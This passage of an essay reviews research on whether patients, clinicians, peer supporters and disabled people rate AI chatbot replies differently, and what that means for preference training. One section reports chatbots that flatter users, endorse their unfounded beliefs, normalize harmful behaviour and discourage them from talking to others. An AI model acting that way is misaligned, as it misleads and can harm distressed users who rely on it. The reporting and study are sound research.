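A German study found nearly the same pattern with patients who mostly had no particular connection to the questions. In *Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?*, Armbruster, Bussmann and colleagues (2024) took 100 questions from an online platform, on subjects from injuries to children's health. Sixty-four patients at a hospital and medical practices and 15 specialists rated replies from ChatGPT and from the platform's doctors. For empathy, the patients gave ChatGPT 4.18 and the doctors 2.70, while the specialists gave them 4.49 and 3.07. The patients again scored both sources lower than the specialists did, by 0.31 and 0.37 points, but the gap between ChatGPT and the doctors was almost the same in both groups (1.48 points for patients and 1.42 for specialists).

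This is a reason to doubt that having cancer made Chen's patients stricter. The drop in Armbruster and colleagues' study was at least as large, and experience of the condition in the question probably didn't cause it. Someone in the hospital with a broken ankle, for example, is an outside rater for a question about a child's ear infection.

In the German study, 16 of ChatGPT's 100 replies were flagged as potentially harmful by at least one specialist, usually because they recommended too much or too little treatment. The specialists rated these replies as less useful than the others (3.93 against 4.59), but the patients rated them just as highly as the rest. Spotting some of the errors took specialist knowledge, such as the fact that gallstones larger than three centimeters raise the risk of cancer.

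The specialists' result is partly circular, because the doctor who flagged a reply also helped to set its usefulness score. In 15 of the 16 flagged cases, the other two specialists saw no danger. Specialists also flagged the human doctors' replies more often than ChatGPT's. Even so, a developer could not have identified any of the flagged replies from the patients' ratings. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a 2026 review, also notes that replies with higher empathy scores sometimes agreed less with the scientific consensus and carried more potential for harm. A developer who recruits patients to rate the kindness of medical replies would still need doctors to check their accuracy.

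### Patients and oncologists in disagreement

In one study the two groups reached opposite conclusions. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients*, collected 4,257 written consultations between cancer patients in China and their oncologists, and had GPT-4 answer the same messages. In some, the patient wanted an explanation of a symptom or test result. In others, they wanted help with a decision about treatment. Three oncologists and 20 people in treatment for cancer scored the empathy of the replies from 1 to 5. The published counts give these averages:

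| Type of message | Raters | Oncologists' replies | GPT-4's replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Oncologists | 2.48 | 4.01 |
| Explanation | Patients | 3.70 | 3.64 |
| Treatment decision | Oncologists | 3.13 | 3.43 |
| Treatment decision | Patients | 3.94 | 2.56 |

On explanations, the oncologists rated GPT-4 as far more empathetic than the human doctors, while the patients saw almost no difference. On treatment decisions, the oncologists slightly favored GPT-4 and the patients strongly favored the human doctors. Preference labels made from the oncologists' scores would therefore train a model in a different direction from labels made from the patients' scores. This is not true of the scores in the Chen or Armbruster studies.

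The oncologists and patients also disagreed about how complete the replies were. The oncologists judged 97.6% of GPT-4's replies about treatment decisions to be fully complete, while the patients judged 35% of the same replies to be less than "moderately complete". The patients found only about half of GPT-4's replies at least moderately trustworthy, compared with 93% of the replies doctors wrote. Bai and colleagues suggest that the oncologists took GPT-4's extra material, such as words of comfort and lifestyle tips, as a sign of empathy, while patients struggled to find the answer in it. This is a guess, because the researchers did not ask the raters for their reasons.

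Another possible reason is that the doctors often knew the patient. Patients who had seen an oncologist for months tended to leave their history out of their messages. If a patient wrote that they felt sick and had no appetite, the oncologist would think of the chemotherapy, but GPT-4 might suggest a change of diet. A patient on the panel could well find that reply uncaring. On Reddit, the doctors were volunteers answering strangers, and they had no more information about them than the chatbot had. That could explain why Chen's patients had no such preference for the human doctors, but the two studies also differed in country, language and AI model.

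The result is less certain than the thousands of consultations suggest, because all the scores came from 23 people. The oncologists' scores came from just two doctors, with a third to settle disagreements. Specialists can disagree as much as the psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study did, so three other oncologists might have sided with the patients. Each patient also had to judge about 850 replies, which is enough to tire a rater. Still, the patients were all in treatment and had all used this kind of messaging, so they resemble the people who would receive the replies more closely than the raters in the other studies do.

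### Raters with lupus, multiple sclerosis and other conditions

Smaller comparisons do not show which result is more typical. Howcroft and colleagues summarize a study in which people with lupus and rheumatologists scored answers about the disease from 0 to 10. For answers in Chinese, the rheumatologists rated ChatGPT 0.48 points above the human doctors, while the patients' difference of 0.18 points could be due to chance. For answers in English, the patients clearly favored ChatGPT, by 1.32 points, while the rheumatologists saw no reliable difference. In a study of thyroid conditions, both patients and surgeons found ChatGPT's replies more empathetic than those written by surgeons.

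By far the largest group of patient raters had multiple sclerosis. In *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, Richter, Buszello and colleagues (2026) report that 1,133 of these patients compared answers from ChatGPT and neurologists. ChatGPT scored 1.38 points higher on an empathy questionnaire scored from 10 to 50, a small advantage of about 0.15 standard deviations, based on only four questions. No neurologists rated the same answers, so we don't know whether they would have seen a larger gap.

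Two studies from 2025 suggest that patients' preferences depend on the task. In *Comparative Analysis of Large Language Model and Physician-Generated Responses*, patients scored an AI's answers about weight-loss surgery 4.1 for empathy and the doctors' answers 3.2. They thought the AI's answers slightly too long and the doctors' too short. In *Patients Prefer Human Empathy, but Not Always Human Wording* (Samardzic, Curkovic and colleagues, 2025), patients at an eye emergency clinic compared a clinician's discharge text with one GPT-5 wrote from the same facts, and they preferred the clinician's for empathy.

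### Illness or medical training

When cancer patients and oncologists disagree about a reply, the patients' experience of illness is only one possible reason. Oncologists have medical training, and they know how hard it is to answer a frightened stranger in a few lines. They may forgive a colleague's curt reply because they have written many themselves. Patients have received such replies, but so have nearly all healthy adults. Comparisons of therapists with people who use mental health services have the same problem.

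Healthy raters without medical training, similar in age and background to the patients, would help to separate these explanations, but none of the studies that had patients and doctors rate the same replies included them. If such raters had given the doctors' replies in Chen's study about 2.0, as the patients did, the difference from the specialists would probably come from medical training, and a developer could get the same scores without recruiting anyone with cancer. If they had given about 2.2, as the specialists did, the illness would be the more likely cause.

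Two studies come close to including this group, but neither chose people for their illness. In *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?* (Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall, 2025), 1,454 Americans recruited online rated replies to 65 of Ayers's questions while imagining that they were the patient. They gave the chatbot 3.25 for empathy and the doctors 2.60, a gap less than half the size of the one in the ratings by Ayers's professionals. The professionals had compared two unlabeled replies, while each online rater read only one and was told, sometimes falsely, whether a doctor or a chatbot had written it, so the smaller gap may not mean that professionals overrate chatbots' empathy. The online raters gave a reply a higher score when they believed a doctor had written it, whoever the real author was. Blinded ratings may therefore overstate how empathetic a reply seems to chatbot users,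 who know its source.

The other study concerned dying patients. In *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, Kokita, Haruna and colleagues (2026) asked 30 doctors and nurses and 15 people from outside health care to rate answers to questions from patients in intensive care and their families. Both groups rated GPT-5's drafts most empathetic after a doctor had revised them, and neither saw a clear difference between the unrevised drafts and replies by doctors alone, so medical training did not change the order. With only 15 lay raters, though, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference, and the researchers did not select raters for having had a relative in intensive care.

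Researchers could also compare oncologists who have had cancer with those who haven't, which would show how the illness affects ratings when the training is the same. Neither Chen's nor Bai's team reports asking the doctors about their own health.

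## Service users, peer supporters and clinicians judging mental health replies

A reply to someone in despair is much harder to check than an answer about gallstones, which medical specialists can compare with established knowledge. One psychiatrist who rated AI replies for Jafari and colleagues said "there's no blood test for a good response." The choice of raters therefore matters more in mental health, where researchers have asked people who use therapy, volunteers who support others and clinicians to judge AI replies.

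### Therapy clients and therapists

Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?*, took 90 questions that licensed therapists had answered on Counsel Chat, a public forum, and had ChatGPT, Gemini or Llama answer each one too. The raters were 150 US adults recruited online and 23 licensed therapists. Each read a therapist's answer and an AI's answer to three questions, without knowing that an AI had written any of them. Both groups scored the AI answers higher for clarity, encouragement, respect and overall appeal. The therapists also found the AI answers more acceptable by professional standards than those written by other therapists.

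The therapists on the forum were writing short public posts, not talking to their own patients, so the result is weak evidence about therapy. The researchers also did not test whether users preferred the AI answers by a larger margin than therapists did, and 23 therapists would have been too few to detect a modest difference.

About 71% of the users had been in therapy. Wang and colleagues examined whether this affected how much higher users scored the AI's answer than the therapist's. Their coefficients for ChatGPT's answers imply the odds ratios below. A ratio under 1 means a group was less inclined to favor ChatGPT than users who had never had therapy.

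| Time in therapy | Users | Odds ratio | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44 | 1 (baseline) | – |
| Under 1 year | 34 | 0.22 | 0.001 |
| 1 to 5 years | 48 | 0.44 | 0.052 |
| 5 to 10 years | 15 | 0.34 | 0.083 |
| Over 10 years | 9 | 0.33 | 0.147 |

People who had been in therapy may have been less impressed by ChatGPT than those who hadn't, but the result is clear only for those with less than a year of therapy, and the pattern doesn't hold for the other models. Compared with users without therapy, those with less than a year were no less favorable to Gemini, and those with more than ten years were more favorable to Llama, though there were only nine of them and each rated a single Llama answer. If therapy taught people to recognize weaknesses in AI answers, it should have lowered their opinion of all three models.

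Time in therapy is also a poor measure of lived experience. Someone with six years of therapy for panic attacks might have rated an answer about a failing marriage, and someone who had never seen a therapist might have rated an answer about depression while living with it.

About three quarters of the users said they would rather take such questions to a human therapist, and only about a quarter of the therapists would recommend chatbots even for general information. The scores therefore don't show that either group wanted a chatbot to answer these questions.

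### Peer supporters and mental health professionals

Peer supporters offer emotional support without a professional license, traditionally to people whose difficulties they have shared. In *Is This Really a Human Peer Supporter?* (Sim, Lee and Choo, 2025), 12 peer supporters in Singapore each held a text conversation with an AI that played a distressed client. A second AI tool suggested replies, which they could use, edit or ignore. Six mental health professionals, mostly counselors, then each reviewed recordings of two conversations.

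The supporters valued companionship and their own way of speaking. One wanted the client to feel "like they are in it together", and another chose not to press after a vague answer. Nine of the 12 used the AI's suggestions, usually after rewriting them, but some supporters found the suggestions generic or "textbook".

The professionals also liked short personal remarks and praised supporters who used the client's own words. But they thought many supporters gave advice before they understood the problem, although Sim and colleagues describe the supporters as trying to avoid advice. The professionals also criticized long messages and guesses about feelings the client had not expressed. They were most concerned when supporters hurried toward solutions after a possible sign of danger, such as the client's wish to "escape from all these".

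Some of what the professionals marked down may be good peer support. One supporter wrote, "I am just like you too", which a counselor thought did not fit the client's low mood. Sim and colleagues point out that such remarks can build solidarity between peers, and that early practical advice can be an ordinary form of care where people value emotional restraint. The client was an AI, so there was no real client to ask whether the remark had helped.

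The study can't show what lived experience adds, because Sim and colleagues do not report how many of the 12 peer supporters had been through mental health difficulties. They recruited the supporters for their training and practice in peer support, and note that in their setting lived experience is "not always a prerequisite" for the role. Two of the professionals also volunteered as peer supporters. The study therefore mainly compares two kinds of training, and a developer who hires peer supporters as raters with lived experience would still have to ask whether they have had mental health difficulties themselves.

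### Disagreement among psychiatrists

Sim and colleagues avoid treating the professionals' opinions as the correct ones, and the study by Jafari and colleagues supports that caution. The three psychiatrists in the Jafari study agreed poorly on all eight factors despite sharing a rubric, and in interviews afterwards each described the purpose of a reply differently.

Psychiatrist A checked every reply for whether it could hurt someone, and generally passed a harmless one even if it offered little. Psychiatrist B cared most about whether the user would seek help, and thought a safe reply could fail by being so cold that the person "closes the chat and doesn't try again." Psychiatrist C looked for cultural context and wanted the AI to be explicit about its limits, since it cannot know how isolated a user is or whom they can turn to. On average, A gave 4.19 out of 5, B gave 3.76 and C gave 3.64.

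Of the three, C gave the replies the lowest scores for empathy but the highest for severity and likelihood of harm, averaging 4.73 and 4.78. On the rubric, a 5 for either harm factor means that a reply poses no foreseeable danger, so by that standard C saw the least danger in the replies. Jafari and colleagues interpret the harm scores the other way round, as evidence that C saw the most danger.

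Averaging such scores can produce a judgment that nobody made. A gave 170 replies a 4 for how clearly they stated the AI's limits, and C gave 163 of those replies a 2. The rubric defines a 4 as a clear statement of the AI's role and a 2 as no disclaimer. The two scores average 3, which means a partial disclaimer.

The psychiatrists disagreed most about replies to people with hallucinations or suicidal thoughts, where their scores lay about 0.60 points from their average. The gap was 0.57 points for self-harm and smallest for ADHD, at 0.46. The difference between suicide and ADHD is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.022), but it is only 0.14 points, so the psychiatrists disagreed in general, and somewhat more where mistakes could do the most harm.

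These ratings show that trained psychiatrists can disagree this much even after preparing together, but three raters are too few to show how common each outlook is. Only one psychiatrist held each outlook, and the three also differed in specialty and years of practice, so any of these differences could explain the scores. Nobody rated a reply twice, so some of the disagreement could come from psychiatrists rating inconsistently. The published profiles don't record whether any of the three had been a patient.

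When the researchers later polled more than 100 psychiatrists at a conference, the audience split almost evenly on safety, empathy and correctness, according to Stanford HAI's *Stanford Study Exposes Major Flaw in AI Mental Health Safety Testing* (2026). This makes it less likely that the original three were unusual, but it doesn't show that the same three outlooks divided the audience.

### Replies that please without helping

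Relying on users instead raises the same problem as the nightly reassurance, which might please the widower without helping him. Suppose he writes that his daughter hasn't called since the funeral because she doesn't care about him. A reply can soothe him by saying how much the silence must hurt, or reframe the situation by suggesting that she may be struggling too. It can also endorse his interpretation by agreeing that she is selfish, which may feel like support but could deepen the rift.

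Chi and colleagues measured these behaviors in three studies. In the first, GPT-5.6 replied to 2,991 Reddit posts by people who were venting or asking for advice. It answered each post three times: once without special instructions, once as a close friend and once as a therapist. Two other AI models scored the replies. Both roles made the replies more soothing. The therapist role also increased reframing by 0.22 standard deviations and reduced endorsement by 0.10, while the friend role reduced reframing by 0.08 and increased endorsement by 0.21. People who were venting got more endorsement than people who asked for advice.

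In the second study, two raters from a university's counseling program scored 60 of the replies. They agreed well about soothing (a weighted kappa of 0.80) and reframing (0.69), but only modestly about endorsement (0.40). The AI judges' scores matched the two raters' average fairly closely on all three behaviors (0.63 to 0.72).

The third study tested 94 US adults without selecting them for clinical training. Each read one post and its three replies. They rated the friend's replies about as helpful as the therapist's (2.87 against 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4). They barely agreed with one another about endorsement (an ICC of 0.08). Their majority votes detected it in 60% of cases, but there were only 30 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 75%. They did better at spotting soothing, catching 86% of cases.

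Training a model on these raters' preference labels would do little to stop it from endorsing what users believe. But Chi and colleagues did not measure how anyone felt or behaved after reading a reply, so they have not shown that endorsement does harm. They also accept that agreeing with a user can be right. If the daughter really has cut her father off, the reply that makes excuses for her may be the worse one, and neither a clinician nor a lay rater can tell from his message whether she has.

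Some of the 94 adults may have been in the user's position, which could have helped or hindered their judgment. A rater who once resented a relative's silence and later learned the reason might quickly spot the endorsement, while one who still feels the resentment might readily approve of it.

### Problems that users report

People who use chatbots for support don't necessarily want agreement. In *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026) surveyed 202 US adults who had recent mental health concerns and had turned to a chatbot for emotional support. Of seven qualities of a reply, they rated honesty about uncertainty and limits most important (4.46 out of 5) and emotional warmth least important (3.99). About 74% said they had encountered sycophancy, and those who encountered it more often tended to report worse outcomes (a correlation of 0.39). One participant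 in *User Perceptions of a Large Language Model–Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal* received plenty of validation but remarked, "It might have been better if it had challenged me." But people can only report the flattery they notice, so they may miss the subtler endorsement that Chi and colleagues measured.

Users also notice problems that a clinician scoring one reply can't see, such as when a sensible reply repeats one they have already received. In Varadarajan and colleagues' survey, 81% of respondents had received generic or repetitive replies, which were associated with worse outcomes almost as strongly as sycophancy was.

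Users also know what stops them from following advice. Their most common reason for turning to AI was not wanting to burden or worry another person (62%), while 31% said they couldn't afford professional help. One participant was afraid to tell a professional how she felt because, if a hospital admitted her, nobody could look after her husband, who had Alzheimer's. A reply telling her to go to an emergency room might get full marks for safety but be useless to her.

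Nearly all participants whose chatbot had suggested professional or crisis support thought it should do so. But people who received that suggestion more often were no more likely to contact a professional afterwards. Those whose chatbot more often suggested a friend, relative or peer were more likely to contact someone they trusted, with the odds about doubling for each step up the frequency scale. These correlations rely on participants' recollections, and people with supportive friends may be more likely to get that suggestion. Still, they are a reason to test the advice to seek professional or crisis support, which clinicians and users both approve of.

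The survey gives another reason not to rely on overall satisfaction. About 75% of participants found their conversations helpful often or very often, and 3% found them harmful that often. But 54% said that a chatbot had at some point normalized harmful behavior, discouraged them from talking to other people or reinforced an unfounded belief. Among people with active suicidal thoughts in the past year, 67% said so. People with suicidal thoughts reported as much benefit as the others, so an overall helpfulness score would not have shown the difference found by asking about specific behaviors.

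### Psychosis, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts

No published study appears to have asked people who have had psychosis to rate AI replies about it. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) describes yes-or-no criteria that AI judges apply, including whether the reply validates a delusion and whether it labels the user's beliefs as delusional. People who have recovered from psychosis could say whether a reply that avoids both mistakes still sounds as if it is humoring them.

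Research on eating disorders has a similar gap. In *Food Noise & False Safety* (2026), one specialist, who was also an author, reviewed 268 AI replies. The participants in *Collective Voice* (2025) had eating disorders, but they talked with a chatbot built around recovered people's stories and did not compare replies. Many pressed it for details of its recovery, and some asked whether it had faced the same setbacks. A rubric about safety and tone would not measure whether a reply answered these questions.

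*Large language models for psychosocial risk assessment* asked people who had experienced suicidal thoughts or self-harm, partner violence or substance misuse to rate GPT-4's and Claude's replies to accounts based on their own disclosures. These raters could judge whether a reply showed an understanding of their situation without having to guess at a stranger's feelings. But the study aimed to compare the two models and the three kinds of risk, not raters with and without lived experience.

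Varadarajan and colleagues come closest to that comparison. Their participants ranked six ways for an AI to answer someone who says they are thinking about killing themselves and partly want to. Three answers mainly engaged with the person, and three gave crisis resources or handed the conversation to a human. The researchers subtracted the average rank of the resource and handoff answers from that of the engaging answers. Scores therefore range from −3, when a participant ranked all the resource and handoff answers at the bottom, to +3, when they ranked them all at the top.

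Participants without suicidal thoughts in the past year averaged +1.30, those with such thoughts averaged +0.54, and those with two or more markers of risk averaged +0.07. Labels from the first group would train a model to favor resources and handoff, while labels from the highest-risk group would train almost no preference either way. Even the first group had recent mental health concerns, so the gap between high-risk participants and outside raters might be larger.

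The averages also don't show how sharply participants disagreed. Of all 202, 22% ranked an immediate connection to a human first and 25% ranked it last. The most popular answer acknowledged what the person had said and then gave standard crisis resources.

People who have been suicidal may want the AI to hand them off less because they know how it feels to disclose something terrible and get a phone number. But suicidal thoughts may also make people avoid help that would protect them, in which case training on their preferences could be dangerous. The rankings fit both explanations, and the survey's question about the past year grouped people in crisis with people who had recovered. Avoidance would be a less convincing explanation if people who are now well, and can say what got them through, also preferred the AI to keep talking. Researchers would still need to follow what users do after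 each kind of reply to learn which one keeps them safer.

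## Disabled and non-disabled raters judging the same text

Most of the studies comparing patients with doctors, or service users with clinicians, did not include a group with neither lived experience nor clinical training. One disability study did include such a group, but its raters scored social media comments instead of AI replies. Other studies show how much disabled people disagree with one another, and only the research on autistic users deals directly with chatbot advice.

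### Scoring prejudice in social media comments

Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha (2025), in *How Toxicity Classifiers and Large Language Models Respond to Ableism*, had disabled and non-disabled people rate 200 comments. The researchers collected comments from Reddit and Twitter, including forums for people with particular disabilities, by searching for words such as "harassment" and "ableist" (ableism is prejudice against disabled people). They added remarks that disabled people had reported in earlier research, and some harmless comments for contrast. Some of the ableist comments were openly hateful. Others were patronizing but perhaps kindly meant, such as "Wow you're so brave for living with a disability."

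The researchers asked 130 disabled and 60 non-disabled people to imagine a disabled person reading each comment online, and to score how ableist it was from 1 to 10. On the ableist comments, disabled raters averaged 7.15 and non-disabled raters 6.19. The effect size, r, which reflects how consistently one group scored the comments higher than the other, was about 0.28. By convention, 0.1 is small, 0.3 medium and 0.5 large.

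The two groups did not differ on the harmless comments, so the disabled raters weren't simply giving higher scores to everything. But both groups scored the ableist comments well above the harmless ones. Given an insulting reply and a neutral one, most people in either group would presumably choose the neutral one, so the gap between the groups' scores might not change their preference labels.

An earlier version of the study, with 100 comments and 100 disabled raters, found a smaller gap across all comments (6.11 against 5.60) that could have been chance. In that version, the two groups' toxicity ratings differed more on openly hateful comments (by 1.09 points) than on subtle ones (by 0.78). This is a reason to doubt that the groups differ because non-disabled people recognize open hatred but miss subtle slights.

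The raters scored randomly assigned comments, regardless of any disability they had, so a blind person might have rated a remark about stuttering. The study therefore tests whether being disabled in general affects ratings. The rater's experience matches the text less closely than when a widowed rater judges a reply to a widower.

### Reasons disabled raters gave

Phutane and colleagues' examples of disagreement compare disabled raters with AI models, and they don't publish both disabled and non-disabled raters' scores for any single comment. In one example, disabled raters gave the comment "You can get disability tax credit if you stutter" an average ableism score of 6.0, while GPT-4 and Gemini averaged 2.0. Gemini treated the comment as factual information about financial help. A disabled rater called it infuriating, because severely disabled people "have to appeal for years to get any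 amount of help." Others found it condescending or false.

A chatbot could easily include that sentence in a list of resources. A non-disabled rater who has never applied for such a benefit may see it only as a useful tip, as standpoint theory would predict.

Disabled raters weren't always stricter, though. Gemini labeled the comment "I pray that God takes away your wheelchair forever!" extremely malicious, while one disabled rater thought that people who say such things often mean well. Another participant said they gave lower scores because they were online so much that they were used to such remarks. This resembles the desensitization that Campbell and colleagues found with repeated jokes and photos.

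The disabled raters also disagreed with one another. When the researchers grouped the scores in the earlier version into low, medium and high, agreement corrected for chance was only 0.25. One of the comments meant to be harmless was "Cochlear implants were an amazing game changer for me." Two of its five disabled raters gave it an 8. The average was 4.4, so the other three must have averaged 2. One rater explained a high score by saying that "an actual Deaf person" might hear the remark as an attempt to change who they are, which suggests that the rater was speaking for Deaf people without being Deaf.

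Phutane and colleagues therefore also scored each comment by the highest rating any disabled person gave it, on the principle that a comment is ableist if one disabled person finds it so. This keeps an objection that only one rater knows enough to raise. But the highest of five scores is usually above the average even if the raters differ only by chance, and it tends to rise as more raters are added.

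In the earlier version, the results for the AI models date from March 2024, so they are weak evidence about current models. On a scale from 0 to 1, three automatic filters for toxic comments gave an average score of about 0.2, while disabled people averaged 0.62 and GPT-4 averaged 0.58. GPT-4's and Gemini's explanations of ableism tended to be general and rarely mentioned how a remark would feel to the person receiving it.

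### Encouragement in India and the United States

*Disability Across Cultures* (Phutane and Vashistha, 2025) had 45 disabled people in India and 130 in the US rate 100 of the comments. These were again social media comments, not AI replies. The Indian raters rated the ableist comments as more ableist on average (6.97 against 6.47 out of 10, r = 0.22). Part of this difference may come from a habit of giving higher scores, because they also rated the 15 harmless comments higher (2.43 against 1.12).

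The averages hide much larger differences on individual comments, in both directions:

| Comment | Ableism score in India | Ableism score in the US |
|---|---|---|
| "It's amazing how positive you are!" | 1.63 | 5.28 |
| "I attended a charity for your disability once, it was very motivating" | 2.80 | 5.78 |
| "But you're so young to be on all this medication!" | 3.30 | 7.04 |
| "Are you sure your partner loves you?" | 8.13 | 0.67 |
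| "All people with disabilities are defective" | 9.56 | 9.11 |

Only three to five people in each country scored each comment, so any one of these gaps could be partly chance. But the raters' explanations differed too. American raters called the encouraging remarks "controlling" and "passive aggressive". Indian raters tended to ask what the speaker had meant, and often concluded that the person was trying to help. One wrote, "sometimes I do want to be commended for being 'positive.'" Americans thought the question about the partner was rude but not ableist, because someone could ask it of anybody. Indian raters wrote about the fear that a partner stays only out of pity.

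The Indian raters strongly disliked pity, even when it was kindly meant. They objected to "Aww, I feel so bad for your children," and some praised a plain offer of help because it didn't come with pity.

Chatbots often praise users for coping, so this difference could easily affect preference labels. If a developer recruited disabled raters only in the US, training on their labels might make the model avoid encouragement that many disabled users in India would welcome. Combining the two groups could produce labels that suit neither. Both groups have lived experience of disability, so recruiting for that alone would not reveal the problem.

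The researchers also translated the comments into both formal and casual Hindi. Indian raters found the casual versions less toxic. For example, "Why don't you get better glasses?" seemed insulting to them in formal Hindi but like a question from a friend in casual Hindi. It is unclear how they would have read either version from a chatbot, because a chatbot is neither a friend nor a stranger on social media.

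### Agreement on a story but not on its sentences

The raters in India and the US differed in culture as well as in their disabilities. In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI*, Smith, Chilton and Bragg (2026) recruited a more uniform group. All 110 participants were disabled, had a university degree and had taken some training or coursework on disability or diversity. Each read a short story about a character with a disability like their own. GPT-4o wrote the stories, but they were fiction rather than replies to a user.

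Participants marked the sentences they thought were ableist. Agreement corrected for chance ranged from 0.18 among people with reduced mobility to 0.40 among people with intellectual or learning disabilities. But in five of the seven disability groups, more than half of participants thought the story as a whole contained ableism.

People can object to the same story but disagree about which part is the problem. In one story, a blind woman named Emily makes coffee and feels "a sense of accomplishment". A third of the participants in a second study called that sentence ableist, for reasons such as excessive praise for an everyday task. Someone else might accept the sentence but object to the story because it treats Emily's ordinary morning as a triumph. This suggests that raters may label AI replies more consistently if they are asked to judge the whole reply rather than mark the offending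 words.

The majorities are weaker evidence than they seem, because Smith and colleagues kept generating new stories until at least two of three disabled people in a pilot test found ableism in them. Even so, the story about autism drew only five comments about ableist themes from at least 15 readers, compared with 14 for the story about a learning disability. The study had no non-disabled participants, so it can't show whether outside raters would have agreed more or less, or about different sentences.

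The second study comes closer to rating AI responses. More than 100 other disabled people compared two critiques of the same story, each of which identified ableist phrases, explained the problem and suggested corrections. GPT-4o wrote one. The researchers compiled the other from the first group's comments, editing early drafts by GPT-4o. Participants thought AIs had written both. They agreed with the two critiques about equally often, but 44% preferred GPT-4o's overall and 23% the one based on disabled people's comments.

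The disabled raters liked the AI critique's consistency and accessible style, though they also valued the emotional depth of the critique compiled from other disabled people's comments. The researchers' editing may have made the compiled critique less coherent than one written by a single person. Still, the result shows that disabled raters won't necessarily prefer a text because its content comes from other disabled people. A developer who collects their preferences may reward clear formatting along with, or instead of, an understanding of disability.

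### Blind and sighted people rating image descriptions

Another study, *Context Matters for Image Descriptions for Accessibility* (Kreiss, Bennett and colleagues, 2022), found that blind or low-vision people and sighted people broadly agreed when rating descriptions of pictures. Blind people often use software that reads web pages aloud, and it can convey a picture only if someone has written a description of it. In the study, 16 blind or low-vision people and 59 sighted people rated 68 such descriptions. Crowdworkers, not an AI, had written them for pictures placed in Wikipedia articles.

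The sighted participants rated each description twice. The first time, they had the same information as a blind reader, only the article and the description, so seeing the picture couldn't explain any disagreement between the two groups. The researchers then revealed the picture and let the sighted participants change their scores, to find out whether seeing it altered their judgment, for example because the description was wrong or left out something important.

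Kreiss and colleagues report these correlations between the two groups' average scores:

| Question | Correlation with blind and low-vision raters |
|---|---|
| How good is the description overall? | About 0.5 |
| How well does it help you imagine the picture? | About 0.5 |
| How much irrelevant information does it add? | About 0.5 |
| How well does it capture relevant information? | Above 0.6 |
| How well does the picture fit the article? | 0.82 before seeing it, 0.67 after |

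Seeing the picture made very little difference to the correlations for overall quality, relevance and irrelevance. The correlation for fit fell, probably because sighted participants could now judge the picture itself, while blind participants still had only the description. The researchers didn't repeat the question about imagining the picture, since it makes little sense to ask someone who is looking at the picture.

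To see what these correlations mean for preference labels, suppose that both groups' average scores follow a bell curve. The chance that the two groups put a random pair of descriptions in the same order is then:

P(same order) = 1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

At a correlation of 0.5, disabled and non-disabled raters would agree on about 67% of pairs of descriptions, compared with 50% by chance. At 0.82, they would agree on about 81%. Some of the disagreement is noise, because only four blind or low-vision people rated each description.

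Kreiss and colleagues call the correlations encouraging. Phutane and Vashistha stress how much disabled raters in India and the US differed, though the two groups' scores had a correlation of 0.55. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the studies used different calculations and material. But "agreement" in one paper and "discrepancy" in another can describe a similar degree of overlap, so a developer should also look at which items the groups scored differently.

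Blind and sighted raters differed most clearly over length. Blind and low-vision raters tended to prefer longer descriptions, and length alone accounted for about 15% of the variation in their scores. Sighted raters' scores were not linked to length, and common guidelines recommend keeping descriptions short. Kreiss told Stanford HAI that development often needs far more data than the small number of blind people can supply, which makes the overall agreement between the groups useful. But a developer who relied only on sighted raters would miss blind and low-vision raters' preference for longer descriptions.

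The finding may not apply to replies to people in distress. For the task studied, researchers could put sighted people in much the same position as a blind reader by hiding a picture, but they have no equally simple way to put an outside rater in the position of a man whose wife has died.

### Autistic users and AI advice

*Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?* (Wohn, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) tested how AI advice changes when a user mentions being autistic. The researchers turned 12 common stereotypes about autistic people into everyday dilemmas with two options. In one, a user who feels drained after a long day asks whether to join coworkers for drinks or politely decline.

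Six AI models answered such questions with and without a mention of autism, giving 345,000 responses. The researchers also tested versions in which the user stated the stereotypical trait or its opposite. If mentioning autism shifted a model's advice in the same direction as stating the trait, the advice seemed to be based on the stereotype that autistic people have that trait.

When a user disclosed autism, most of the models more often advised avoiding social events, confrontations, new experiences and romantic relationships, in line with four of the stereotypes. The models included GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which newer systems have since overtaken, so the size of the shift may have changed.

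The researchers then interviewed 11 autistic people about these patterns. Some found the cautious advice affirming and supportive. Others found it infantilizing and worried that it would discourage vulnerable users from meeting their social needs. Either view could be right, depending on the user. Someone exhausted by hiding their autism at work may need to hear that it's fine to go home, while someone who has turned down every invitation for a year may need encouragement to accept one. An autistic rater who sees only the message about drinks can't tell which of these people wrote it.

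Eleven interviews can't show how common each view is, and the study made no comparison with non-autistic people. But the interviews do suggest that a developer would learn more by asking autistic raters why they prefer a reply than by counting their votes. An even split in votes could mean that the replies are equally good, or that each is right for a different kind of user.

Wohn and colleagues also describe a 2024 study by Jang and colleagues, in which autistic workers seeking advice about communication at work preferred a chatbot to a human adviser who was working with the researchers. The workers liked the chatbot's structured answers, earnest tone and convenience, though some complained that it jumped to wrong conclusions about them. Because they were judging AI replies to their own questions, the study is closer to real use than ratings of strangers' comments are.

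Professionals who reviewed the advice were more worried. They thought it could be misleading or harmful, and that it often assumed the point of view of someone who isn't autistic. Some autistic users may have missed this assumption, even though they might seem the most likely to notice it, and others may have wanted such advice. A worker in a meeting with non-autistic colleagues may need to know how those colleagues will interpret what they say. The professionals' objection could still be right if the worker has to hide their autism all day to follow the advice, which may help them in the meeting but harm them over time.

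## Experiments with rater pools recruited for identity or experience

Researchers have tested the effects of deliberately recruiting raters from a particular group, but mostly with hostile comments from news sites and social media. None of these experiments focused on AI replies to people in distress. The raters usually judged whether a text would offend or harm somebody, which is a different task from choosing between two well-meant replies to a widower.

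### Three pools rating the same comments

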